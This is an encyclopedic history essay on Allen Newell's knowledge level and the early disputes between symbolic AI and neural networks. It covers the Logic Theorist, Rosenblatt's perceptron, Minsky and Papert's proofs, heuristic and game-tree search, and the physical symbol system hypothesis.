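# Newell's knowledge level and the early disputes between symbolic and neural approaches to AI

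## Symbols, networks and levels of description

The knowledge level describes an intelligent system by what it knows, what it wants and what it can do, leaving out the program and hardware that produce its behaviour. Allen Newell, an American computer scientist and psychologist who had helped to found artificial intelligence (AI), proposed it in August 1980. He argued that this level has its own law, the principle of rationality, by which an agent selects actions that it knows will lead to its goals. Newell placed the knowledge level directly above the level of the program and its symbols, which is itself above the circuits that carry out the program.

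By 1980, AI researchers had been arguing for about 25 years over what intelligence is made of. One dispute was over whether to use programs that manipulate symbols or networks of simple units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Researchers who favored symbols also disagreed about whether a clever program needs mostly search or mostly knowledge, and whether logic is a good language for representing that knowledge. Newell was addressing the dispute over logic. His argument does not involve neural networks, but it has implications for them because he held that knowledge depends on symbols, and a network may contain nothing that looks like a symbol.

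### Newell and the 1980 address

Newell (1927–1992) studied physics at Stanford, where he also took courses from George Polya, a mathematician who taught problem solving as a skill with its own rules of thumb. After a year of graduate mathematics at Princeton, he left for the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, where he helped to build a full-scale mock-up of an air-defence station for studying how crews work together. No equipment existed to simulate the radar pictures the crews needed, so Newell and a RAND programmer, Cliff Shaw, used a card-fed calculator to work out the aeroplanes' positions and print them as maps. Herbert Simon recalled in *Allen Newell* (1997), a memoir of his old collaborator, that all three men learned from the maps that computers could do more than arithmetic. Newell told Arthur Norberg in *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991) that he had never done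 any numerical computing.

Simon, an organisation theorist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh (now Carnegie Mellon University), met Newell in 1952 while consulting for RAND. In the autumn of 1954 (Simon put it in September, Newell in mid-November), Newell heard Oliver Selfridge describe a running program that recognised letters and other patterns. He called this his conversion experience, though pattern recognition later became the speciality of the rival neural camp. Within months he had moved to Pittsburgh, and with Simon and Shaw he wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) dates its first proof to 9 August 1956. Newell joined the Carnegie faculty in 1961 and stayed.

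Newell was the first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and he gave its first presidential address at Stanford on 19 August 1980. In the address, *The Knowledge Level*, he took up a technical question, the nature of knowledge and its relation to representation.

The text of Newell's 1980 address appeared three times. Carnegie-Mellon's computer science department issued it in July 1981 as a report, Newell's *The Knowledge Level* (1981), with a notice that two periodicals would print it. *AI Magazine*, the association's own periodical, printed it later that year as *The Knowledge Level: Presidential Address*. The research journal *Artificial Intelligence* followed with Newell's *The Knowledge Level* (1982), in volume 18, which is the version academic authors usually cite. The dates 1980, 1981 and 1982 therefore all refer to the same work. Even Laird and Rosenbloom,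 who had worked with Newell for years, misdated the address to 1982.

### Two ways to find the way home

Suppose a woman works on one side of a river and lives on the other. She can drive home over a bridge or through a tunnel, and she wants a machine to choose.

A symbolic program for this job stores the statements that roads lead from OFFICE to BRIDGE, BRIDGE to HOME, OFFICE to TUNNEL and TUNNEL to HOME, and that BRIDGE is closed. It also stores a rule that the car may go from one place to another if a road leads there and the destination is not closed. The program starts at OFFICE, uses the rule to reject BRIDGE and accept TUNNEL, then applies it again to reach HOME.

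BRIDGE, in this program, is a symbol. It is a token that the program can store, copy and compare with other tokens, and it stands for the bridge. The letters are arbitrary. If a programmer changed BRIDGE to X17 in every line, the program would run exactly as before.

A neural network does the job with sums. In the description given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such networks are simplified models of the brain, with many units in the role of neurons and with weights that measure how strongly one unit connects to another. Take a very small one with three input units, for rush hour, rain and weekend. Each has the value 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Two output units, one for the bridge and one for the tunnel, each multiply every input by a weight and add up the results. On a wet weekday at six in the evening the arithmetic might go like this:

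| Input | Value now | Weight to "bridge" | Weight to "tunnel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush hour | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| Rain | 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Weekend | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Sum** | | **−0.5** | **0.1** |

The tunnel has the higher sum, so it is the answer. On a wet Saturday with no rush hour, the sums would be 0.9 for the bridge and −0.3 for the tunnel, so the answer would be the bridge. The weight of −0.8, together with the other weights, has the effect of a rule that the bridge jams at rush hour, though no line states that rule. A programmer does not have to pick the weights by hand, because a training procedure can adjust them after wrong answers on example trips. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron rule of the 1950s is an early example of such a procedure.

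This toy network is unusually easy to interpret because each of its inputs has a name. Useful networks have many more units, including hidden units between the inputs and the outputs. As Paul Smolensky pointed out in *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), hidden units represent neither inputs nor outputs, so nobody specifies what their values should be, even during training. One hidden unit might come to respond a little to wet Fridays and a little to football matches, without matching any concept a driver could name.

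If the bridge reopens, a programmer only has to delete one statement from the symbolic program. The small network has no such statement and no input for closures, so an engineer who wanted one would have to add a unit and retrain the weights. However, given records of enough past trips, a network can combine a hundred faint cues about traffic that no programmer has managed to put into rules.

### Search and representation

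With two crossings, the symbolic program can try every sequence of turns. In a city where every junction offers three onward streets and home lies 20 junctions away, there are 3²⁰ possible sequences, about 3.5 billion. A program searching that many combinations needs guidance about where to look first.

Heuristic search uses that kind of advice, rules of thumb that usually help but guarantee nothing. For example, the heuristic "Try the streets that point towards home" works well over most of the city but occasionally leads to a dead end on the riverbank. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) contrasted heuristics with algorithms, a word his colleagues in the 1950s reserved for procedures certain to solve the problem. Simon, who credited Polya with the idea, called heuristic "the art of guided search".

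Laird and Rosenbloom used a longer journey to show how the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell, Shaw and Simon began in 1957, applied a heuristic of this sort. A traveller in Pittsburgh wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The biggest difference between her location and her goal is the distance of more than 2,000 miles, and a flight is the action that best reduces a difference of that size. She cannot board one yet because she is not at an airport and has no ticket. Getting to the airport and buying a ticket become smaller problems, which the program works on in the same way. It generates situations as it needs them instead of listing every place a traveller might be, and only a small fraction of the possible situations come up.

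All of this assumes that the machine holds the streets, or the flights, in some form, which is called a representation. The roads can be represented by the stored statements about OFFICE and BRIDGE, by a map, or by a list of turns ("left, second right, straight on"). Each representation makes different things easy. The list of turns takes no thought to follow but is useless once a road on the route is closed. The map is still useful then, but somebody has to search it for a way round.

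Newell insisted that a data structure represents something only because of the processes that read it, change it and act on it. By itself, he wrote, it is "impotent". Directions written in Finnish, similarly, are useless to a driver who can't read Finnish. Much of the later dispute depends on whether a table of weights, together with the arithmetic that uses it, also counts as a representation.

### Three descriptions of one machine

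Suppose the symbolic program is in a box on the dashboard. At six o'clock its screen shows the word TUNNEL, and three people explain why.

An electrical engineer says that a high voltage on one line switched a transistor, which lowered the voltage on another line, and so on through millions of steps until certain points on the screen lit up. A programmer says that the program looked up BRIDGE, found the statement that it was closed, dropped that option and went on to TUNNEL. A passenger says that the box knows the bridge is closed and wants to get them home, so it chose the tunnel.

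The three explanations are compatible because each belongs to a different level of description, with its own vocabulary and laws. The engineer relies on the laws of electricity, the programmer on the rules of the programming language, and the passenger on the assumption that the box will use what it knows to get what it wants. Newell set formal conditions for what counts as a level in a computer and listed the medium at each level, from lowest to highest: electrons in the devices, voltages in the circuits, bits in the logic, and symbolic expressions in the program. He also noticed that people working at one level need to know little about the level below, as when programmers work with hardly any knowledge of electronics.

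The passenger's level of description is convenient because it requires the least knowledge of what is inside the box. People describe one another this way all the time. In one of Newell's examples, "Sure, he'll fix it. He knows about cars", the speaker predicts what a friend will do without any theory of the friend's brain. The passenger's description can also stay the same when a manufacturer replaces the chips and keeps the program, or rewrites the program to use a map instead of a list of statements.

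The knowledge-level description has limits. Suppose the box runs out of time mid-search and shows BRIDGE, although the closure is in its memory. The programmer can explain what went wrong, but the passenger can say only that the box knew better. Newell acknowledged this, calling the knowledge level an approximation that sometimes predicts behaviour and often does not.

### Labels that shifted

Looking back in 1983, Newell described the two camps as working on "symbolic" and "continuous" systems. By continuous systems he meant those that researchers describe with smoothly varying quantities, whether in differential equations, networks of excitation and inhibition, or statistical models. He matched symbolic systems to the program level of a computer and continuous systems to the circuit level, so on his account the two camps were looking for intelligence at different levels of the same system.

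Some early neural models were discrete, so "continuous" and "neural" did not mean the same thing. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of idealised nerve cells that are either on or off. Newell assigned these networks to the logic level, which lies between circuits and programs.

The term "subsymbolic" came later still. Smolensky was already using it in *Connectionist AI, Symbolic AI, and the Brain* (1987) for a level between the neural and the symbolic, where he expected to find the general formal principles of cognition. (Connectionism is the programme of explaining and building intelligence with neural networks.) Writers often trace the term to his 1988 article, which made it standard. "Continuous" describes the kind of mathematics a system has, while "subsymbolic" means that its basic elements do not each stand for a concept, as with the hidden unit that responds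 to wet Fridays and football. Calling the pattern recognisers of the 1950s subsymbolic therefore describes them in terms of a later theory.

Suppose a trained network replaces the symbolic program in the dashboard box. At six on a wet weekday, the screen still shows TUNNEL, and the passenger still says that the box knows the bridge is slow at this hour and wants to get them home. The engineer's description of the voltages also changes little. But the programmer's description, in which the machine looked up BRIDGE and found a statement about it, no longer applies. If the network runs on an ordinary computer, the box still contains symbols, but they stand for weights and units, and none of them needs to stand for a bridge.

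In 1976, Newell and Simon proposed that a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. By this they meant a physical machine that stores, combines and transforms symbol structures, as a general-purpose computer does. Describing a system at the knowledge level, by its knowledge and goals, does not show whether it has symbols underneath, because the description leaves out the system's internal mechanism.

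## 1955–1971: how AI separated from neural networks

Until the early 1960s, the people who wrote symbolic programs and the people who built neural networks went to the same conferences and followed one another's work. By 1980 they mostly worked in different university departments. Newell tried to explain how they separated in his 1983 essay on the history of AI, which he first put together for graduate students who wanted more historical perspective.

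Newell told the history through "intellectual issues", meaning disputes that people framed as a choice between two things, like nature versus nurture. He gave each one a rough starting date and, if it had died down, an end date. He listed about thirty issues over 25 years, with some fifteen active at any one time. He knew this was an odd way to write history, and ten years earlier he had complained that cognitive psychologists used dichotomies as substitutes for theories. But AI was too young for anyone to be sure which of its discoveries would matter, and its researchers expressed most of their ideas as programs rather than theories. He warned readers that he was "not just a participant but a partisan" in some of the disputes, and told them to take his list "soaked in a barrel of brine".

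The issues came in clusters, so that anyone who knew a researcher's side in one quarrel could often guess the others. Newell found six clusters. The one he labelled "AI versus Cybernetics" is his explanation of the split with neural networks. Cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, had dominated work on mechanical minds until the mid-1950s. Its cluster has five issues:

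| Issue | AI | Cybernetics and pattern recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Programs that manipulate symbols | Networks and equations with continuous quantities |
| Kind of task | Solving problems: games, proofs, puzzles | Recognising letters, speech and images |
| Science to learn from | Psychology | Neurophysiology |
| Aim | A machine that performs a hard task | A machine that learns |
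| Order of work | One step at a time (serial) | Many units at once (parallel) |

Cyberneticians had firm views only on continuous systems and neurophysiology, and the interest in recognition and learning came from engineers working on pattern recognition. Newell added the issue of serial versus parallel processing almost as an afterthought, because he could not remember anybody arguing about it much.

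Newell thought that the choice of system came first and led to the other choices. A researcher who thinks in programs looks for tasks that break into steps, such as proofs, while one who thinks in graded signals looks for tasks that require combining many faint cues. The choice of psychology is the clearest case. Experimental psychologists in the 1950s mostly explained behaviour by links between stimulus and response, which look more like a network than a program. AI researchers brought the idea of symbolic systems into psychology, so they can't have got their preference for symbols from it.

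### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Simon and Shaw's Logic Theorist is on the AI side of every row in the table. It looked for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It started with five axioms and worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove.

The Logic Theorist's simplest method was substitution. One axiom is that "p or p" implies p. The program could replace p with any expression, and replacing it with "not-p" gave the line "not-p or not-p" implies not-p. *Principia* defines "A implies B" as "not-A or B", so "not-p or not-p" means the same as "p implies not-p". This proved the first theorem on the program's list, that if p implies not-p, then not-p.

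When substitution failed, the program looked for an earlier theorem that would turn the problem into an easier one. Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, got the original code of two versions of the program running again, and they printed a proof of this kind from the 1963 version. Suppose p means that the bridge is open and q that the tunnel is open. The program had to prove that if the bridge is not open, then, if at least one of the two is open, the tunnel is. With an arrow for "implies", the goal was:

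not-p → ((p or q) → q)

The program found an earlier theorem, (A or B) → (not-A → B), whose conclusion had the same form as the goal. If A is p and B is "(p or q) → q", the conclusion is the goal. The program then had to prove the left-hand side, "p or ((p or q) → q)". This was also an earlier theorem, so the search stopped. The run took three subproblems and four substitution attempts. The program could also build chains, proving that A implies C by finding some B in between.

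None of these methods is certain to lead to a proof, so the program was an example of heuristic search. In 1956 Newell and Simon expected it to prove the theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. They had tested it by hand, with Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students acting out the parts of the program. When a revised version ran on RAND's computer, it proved 38 of the chapter's first 52 theorems. For each attempt it could use all the earlier theorems, including any it had failed to prove. One of its proofs was shorter than the original, and Simon showed it to Russell, who was delighted.

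The 1956 code had probably never run on a machine until Moews and Shrager tried it. After they repaired a number of bugs, it proved 40 of the 52 theorems. They could not match the time and memory limits of the 1957 experiment because Newell, Shaw and Simon do not seem to have stated them. Their result makes the famous figure of 38 believable but does not exactly reproduce it. They also noticed that the 1956 program could detect when it had found a proof but could not print it.

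### Wang's prover and the quarrel over heuristics

One of the failures was the formula "p or not-not-not-p", which Newell, Shaw and Simon explained their program could never prove. A logic student can settle it in two lines. If p is true, the formula is true because its first half is. If p is false, the formula is true because not-not-not-p is.

The same check works on all 52 theorems. It consists of listing every combination of true and false for the letters and seeing whether the formula comes out true each time, which takes four lines for two letters and eight for three. Logicians had shown by the 1920s that a formula passes this check exactly when it can be proved from *Principia*'s axioms for this part of logic. The Logic Theorist was therefore searching, with no guarantee of success, for answers that a routine algorithm was sure to find.

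In 1960, the logician Hao Wang published a theorem prover that used results from mathematical logic, and Newell conceded that it performed much better than the Logic Theorist. Wang argued that anyone who wanted good theorem provers should start from what logicians already knew. AI researchers replied that they were trying to find out how people solve such problems, so the best possible analysis of the task was irrelevant.

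That reply conceded the contest over theorem proving. A better argument for heuristics was that they are useful where a method guaranteed to work is too slow or does not exist. The number of lines in a truth table doubles with every new letter, so a formula with 30 letters needs more than a billion. For the richer logic that most of mathematics uses, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide every case. The theorems in the Logic Theorist's test were too easy to show this advantage of heuristics.

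The quarrel separated AI from the rest of computer science rather than from neural networks. Engineers were taught to study a problem, find the best solution and then program it. Newell admitted that a program full of half-analysed rules of thumb looked odd or even frivolous to someone with that training. The leaders of MACSYMA, an algebra system that had grown out of two AI projects, declared it "not part of AI". Newell thought the argument had faded by the mid-1960s, shortly before theorem proving returned to AI in a more powerful form.

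### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, took the neural approach. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) proposed a network to explain how an organism senses the world, in what form it stores what it has learned, and how the stored information affects recognition and behaviour. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the Mark I, the version that the laboratory built. The machine had a "retina" of 400 input units in a 20-by-20 square, 512 association units behind it, and eight output units. Each association unit had fixed connections to at most 40 points of the retina. Learning changed only the weights between the association units and the outputs.

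The learning rule is simple enough to run by hand. Take one output unit with two inputs, and suppose that the bridge jams if it is rush hour, if there is a football match, or both. The first input, x₁, is 1 at rush hour and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if there is a match. The unit works out the sum

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and outputs 1 ("jam") if s is above zero, and 0 if it is not. The number b acts as a weight on an extra input that is always 1. After a right answer, nothing changes. If the unit outputs 0 when it should output 1, add each input to its own weight and add 1 to b. If it outputs 1 when it should output 0, subtract them instead.

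Start with all three numbers at zero and show the unit the four possible evenings in turn: neither, match only, rush hour only, both. It makes four mistakes:

| Round | Evening | Sum | Output | Right answer | New w₁, w₂, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | Rush hour only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

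From then on the unit gets every evening right. The sum is now x₁ + x₂, which is above zero whenever at least one input is 1, so the unit has learned the logical function OR.

The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that if any set of weights classifies all the examples correctly, the rule will reach such a set after a finite number of corrections. Albert Novikoff gave a short proof in 1962. Count b as one more weight and treat the weights as a vector, w. Let u be a vector of length 1 that gets every example right, let γ be the smallest absolute value of the sums that u produces, and let R be the length of the longest input. Every correction moves w at least γ further in the direction of u, so after k corrections w is at least kγ long. But the rule corrects w only after a wrong answer, so each correction adds at most R² to the square of w's length, and w is at most R√k long. Both limits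 can hold only if k is at most (R/γ)². For the bridge, R² is 3 and the best possible γ is ⅓, so the unit could not have made more than 27 mistakes.

The theorem applies only if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. If no such set exists, the rule never stops correcting the weights. The theorem also does not guarantee the right answer on an example outside the training set.

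In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research, which funded the project, showed the press in Washington a perceptron simulated on an IBM computer. Squares appeared at random on the left or right of the field, and the program identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. *The New York Times* reported that the navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt later compared the newspapers to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But that same summer Rosenblatt (1958) had introduced the perceptron in his laboratory's magazine as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind".

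The demonstration was easier than it looked because, as Olazaran explained, the perceptron grouped figures by how much of the retina they shared. It could learn "left" because two squares on the left overlap. But a square on the left and a square on the right share no points, so it could not tell that they were the same shape. Rosenblatt acknowledged this limitation in print, and in 1962 he published a list of fifteen unsolved problems. One of those that baffled him most was how to separate a figure from its background.

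### What Minsky and Papert proved

A staircase lamp with a switch at each end is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this function exclusive-or. Suppose that a single unit could compute it, with the two switches as inputs. Its weights would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Both switches down, lamp off: b ≤ 0
- First switch up, lamp on: w₁ + b > 0
- Second switch up, lamp on: w₂ + b > 0
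- Both switches up, lamp off: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy both, so training cannot find values that work.

Adding one hidden unit between the switches and the output lets the network compute exclusive-or. The hidden unit turns on only when both switches are up. Each switch has a weight of 1 to the output, the hidden unit has a weight of −2, and the output turns on when its sum passes 0.5. With one switch up, the sum is 1 and the output turns on, but with both up, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it stays off. Network researchers knew this well. In 1961 J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or in a review article to show what a single layer could not do, and added that nobody had found a general way to train the layers between input and output.

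Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proved much more general results in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They let each association unit compute any function of the points it was connected to, and asked how many points that had to be for a perceptron to solve a given problem. They proved that for parity, which is whether the number of lit points on the retina is odd or even, at least one unit must be connected to every point. (With two points, parity is exclusive-or.) For connectedness, which is whether a figure is all in one piece, the number of points that some unit must be connected to grows without limit as the retina gets larger. A perceptron is supposed to work by adding up the results of many small, local computations, and neither problem can be solved that way.

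They also studied perceptrons in which each association unit takes input from only a small patch of the retina. The proof that these perceptrons cannot detect connectedness uses the same arithmetic as the staircase lamp. Each figure in the proof has three long horizontal lines, with a short vertical stroke at each end joining the middle line to either the top or the bottom one. If both strokes go up, the bottom line is disconnected, and if both go down, the top line is. If one goes up and the other down, the whole figure is connected. No unit's patch covers both ends, so each end contributes to the sum independently. The perceptron would have to output "connected" only when exactly one stroke goes down, and the four inequalities rule that out.

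Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary serial computer can solve both problems with short programs, and that connectedness needs very little memory. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people can't solve them at a glance either. Nobody can look at a newspaper photograph and see whether the number of dots is odd. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, which is what Rosenblatt wanted it to be, but it is little help to an engineer who needs a machine that can tell one object from two.

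All these theorems are about networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about deeper networks. They wrote of "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and in the same passage called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. They also allowed that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem for networks with many layers.

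### Did the book end network research?

In the familiar story, *Perceptrons* ended research on neural networks. *Historical Context and Timeline*, a chapter of university course notes, still describes a "devastating critique" in 1969 and an "AI winter" that nearly ended the field. Papert found his own part in the story comical. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert website, he retold it as a fairy tale in which cybernetics had two daughters, one natural and one artificial.

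The dates do not fit that account. In 1989 Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that two of the three leading American groups had left neural network research by about 1966. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had a successful learning rule for single-layer networks and spent years looking for one that would train several layers. Widrow recalled the effort roughly as "We tried, and tried." The group then applied its rule to antennas, where it worked very well, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used it on telephone lines. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute met the same obstacle and also ran short of money. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach its members the symbolic programming language LISP, and then built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its actions with symbols.

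Minsky's arguments could still have done some damage before the book appeared. He and Rosenblatt, who had attended the same high school, argued in public at conferences from the late 1950s, and their debates were a popular spectacle. Rosenblatt (1962) recommended an article by Minsky to students as an "entertaining" statement of the opposing view. Minsky had also been a consultant to the Stanford Research Institute, and Rosen told Olazaran that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". But when Widrow and Rosen explained what had stopped them, both named the lack of a method for training more than one layer, a problem they did not need Minsky to point out.

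Funding also played a part in the split. The navy had supported Rosenblatt's work in Buffalo since July 1957, but symbolic AI had a richer funder, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, an online course chapter and a weak source, Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research described a large funding gap between the two. Rosen needed up to two years to sell the Shakey project to ARPA, partly because some of the people he had to persuade disliked perceptrons. Papert wrote in 1988 that he and Minsky had been driven in part by seeing "funding and research energy" go to waste on networks.

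Olazaran (1996) went further in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, arguing that people read the proofs as a reason to abandon networks because symbolic AI had by then become the established approach, with its own funding and authority, and that the proofs could be read in other ways. His method makes this conclusion a little too easy to reach. He belonged to a school of sociology which assumes that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, and he relied on interviews given twenty years later, when networks were popular again. Even without his sociology, though, the departures of 1965 and 1966 still happened, and the "sterile" remark was still a guess. Most likely, network research stalled because nobody could train hidden units, and the book then discouraged people from trying again.

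Newell's writing gives little support to the familiar story that *Perceptrons* separated AI from neural networks. He reviewed the book for *Science* in 1969 under the title *A Step toward the Understanding of Information Processes*, but did not mention it in his 1983 essay. There he dated the split between AI and pattern recognition to about 1965 and said he knew of no single event that marked it.

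### The conference of 1971

Newell recalled that in 1971 the second International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, held in London, resolved to stop accepting papers on pure pattern recognition. He thought this only confirmed a split that had already happened, with researchers who worked on continuous systems settling in electrical engineering departments and AI researchers in the new computer science departments. Rosenblatt, who had kept working on perceptrons while fewer and fewer others did, drowned in a boating accident the same year.

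The word "pure" was important because AI researchers were by then working on recognition themselves. In 1965 Larry Roberts had published a program that took a picture of solid blocks, turned it into a line drawing and compared the drawing with stored descriptions of shapes. It produced a symbolic description of the scene, whereas a perceptron could only put the whole picture in a category. AI researchers accepted work on vision as long as it used symbols, so the conference excluded a method more than a subject.

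Newell listed the disputes over recognition, neurophysiology, learning and parallel machines as ending in 1965 and starting again by 1980. The dispute over symbolic and continuous systems has no end date on his list. He rejected the idea that each dispute returned in a more refined form. The second dispute about parallel machines, for example, concerned Hearsay-II, a speech program in which a few dozen specialised processes shared a common workspace, and had little to do with perceptrons. He guessed that scientists keep running into questions that can't be settled permanently, such as whether nature is continuous or discrete, and turn them into disputes about their current work.

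This is hard to test because Newell never defined what counts as an issue, and under a loose enough label any two disputes can look the same. But he did predict the next return. A group of researchers inspired by the brain had begun to call their work "the new connectionism", and he expected it to become a substantial field again, "this time within AI".

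## 1965–1980: does intelligence come from search or from knowledge?

By 1965, AI researchers could see that their main programs all used heuristic search, whether they proved theorems, played draughts or balanced assembly lines. Newell recalled that until then people had thought of these programs only as very complex, with no structure in common. Within a few years, some researchers were arguing that a program's intelligence comes mostly from extensive knowledge of its subject rather than from search.

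### How heuristic search works

A program that uses heuristic search represents each situation in a problem as a state. It has operators, which turn one state into another, and a goal test, which checks whether a state is a solution. It also needs some way to choose what to try next, often an evaluation function that gives each state a score.

The eight-puzzle is a simple search problem. Eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three frame with one gap, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order, with the gap in the bottom right corner. Each arrangement is a state, and each slide is an operator. A player can reach 181,440 arrangements from any starting position. One evaluation function counts the tiles that are out of place, so lower scores are better.

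Suppose the top row is 1, 2, 3, the middle row is 4, gap, 6, and the bottom row is 7, 5, 8. Only the 5 and the 8 are out of place, so the score is 2. Four tiles can slide into the gap. Moving the 5 up lowers the score to 1, while moving the 2, 4 or 6 raises it to 3. The program therefore moves the 5, then slides the 8 left and reaches the goal.

The score can also mislead, because many arrangements can be solved only by moving a correctly placed tile out of the way. A best-first search allows for this by keeping a list of every state it has reached but not yet explored. It always continues from the state with the best score, so when one path gets worse it can go back to another path.

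### Looking ahead in chess

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in an average position, according to Marsland's *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (1986). Looking six moves ahead, three by each side, leads to 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions. A program can rarely search as far as checkmate, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions there, mostly by counting pieces. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this combination of search and evaluation the cornerstone of game-playing programs since the days of Alan Turing and Claude Shannon.

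The program works backwards from the scores, assuming that each player will choose their best move. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning lets it do this without examining every position. Suppose the program is playing White and has found that its first possible move leaves the game level, even after Black's best reply. It then examines a second move and finds that one of Black's replies wins a knight. Black may have 34 other replies, and one of them may be even stronger, but the program can skip them because the second move is already worse than the first.

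The largest possible saving is easy to work out. To prove that White can do at least as well as the program's answer, the search needs one good move at each of White's three turns, but it must check all 35 replies at each of Black's. That makes 35³, or 42,875, final positions. To prove that White can do no better, it must check every White move but needs only one good reply to each, which makes another 42,875. The two sets share one position, the one that both players reach with their best moves. The total is therefore

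35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749

which is about 21,000 times fewer than before. Marsland gave the general formula, for W moves per position and a depth of D, as W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1, where the brackets round D/2 up and down. He credited Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore with the most elegant proof.

A program gets the full saving only if it looks at the best move first in every position, and a program that could do that would not need to search. Programmers therefore use rules of thumb to order the moves. Many programs try captures first, because a capture is often the reply that shows a move to be bad. A poor order slows the search, but alpha-beta still gives the same answer as a full search to the same depth.

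Programmers can cut the search further by dropping moves that merely look unpromising. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026) recounts that Shannon had already distinguished in 1950 between Type A programs, which search fairly uniformly, and Type B programs, which follow only promising lines. Marsland found the selective approach attractive but dangerous, because it can discard the one move that matters.

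A program that searches every move can still miss a loss that lies beyond its search depth. In one of Marsland's positions, Black is about to lose the queen to a bishop. Black can delay this by putting four pawns in the bishop's path, one after another, and the bishop takes each in turn. These pawn moves and captures take eight moves, so a program that looks only eight moves ahead never reaches the loss of the queen. It scores the position as if giving up four pawns had saved the queen. A human player who understands why the pawns cannot help can reject the plan without searching.

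### The two hypotheses of 1975

Newell and Simon made search part of a general theory of intelligence in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture of October 1975. They proposed two hypotheses, which they compared with the germ theory of disease. Both hypotheses were broad claims about what kind of thing to look for, based on evidence rather than proof.

The physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Besides storing and transforming symbol structures, which Newell and Simon called expressions, the system must be able to use them in two ways:

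- An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in a way that depends on it.
- The system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process, as a computer does with a stored program.

A symbol must also be able to designate any expression, the system must be able to build and alter any expression, and its memory must be practically unlimited. An ordinary computer running LISP comes very close to this description. Newell and Simon said the definition itself was not new. Their new claim was about intelligence, by which they meant behaviour as broad as a human's, suited to the system's own ends and adapted to its surroundings.

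"Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out to be a physical symbol system. A single animal or machine that had general intelligence without being one would refute this. Newell and Simon pointed out that germ theory remains important although many diseases have other causes. The comparison makes their hypothesis look a little safer than it is, because a claim of necessity allows no exceptions.

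"Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. This claim is harder to refute, because when a program fails, defenders of the claim can always say that somebody will find a better way to organise the system. Only a long run of failures would count against the claim.

Newell and Simon cited twenty years of programs as evidence of sufficiency. Chess programs had gone from barely managing legal play to competing with serious amateurs, and other programs could handle some language, interpret scenes or write code. They acknowledged that few programs performed like experts, and that those that had to see, hear or move around were far below human ability. They attributed part of that gap to the parallel processing built into the human eye and ear.

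Their evidence for necessity came from psychology. They and others had recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, then written programs that went through similar steps. Many ideas in the General Problem Solver came from these records. The records are good evidence about puzzles that people solve in steps they can describe, but they do not show how people recognise faces.

Newell and Simon also argued that the hypothesis had no serious rival. They considered behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, and found that both were too vague and that neither could show its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour. They did not discuss neural networks as a rival here. That was understandable in 1975, but the lack of competition was weak evidence for the hypothesis, since network researchers had stopped mainly because they could not train hidden units.

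### Search without much searching

According to the heuristic search hypothesis, symbol systems solve problems by generating symbol structures and modifying them until one passes the test for a solution. A system that solved hard problems in some other way, with limited time and computing power, would refute the hypothesis.

Newell and Simon used "search" so broadly, however, that such a system is hard to imagine and the hypothesis excludes very little. One of their examples was an equation of the form AX + B = CX + D, such as 5X + 2 = 3X + 8. A program could try one number after another. A better program subtracts 3X from both sides to remove it from the right, which gives 2X + 2 = 8. It then subtracts 2 and divides by 2 to get X = 3. This program never takes a wrong step, yet Newell and Simon still counted its work as search, through a tree with only one branch at each step.

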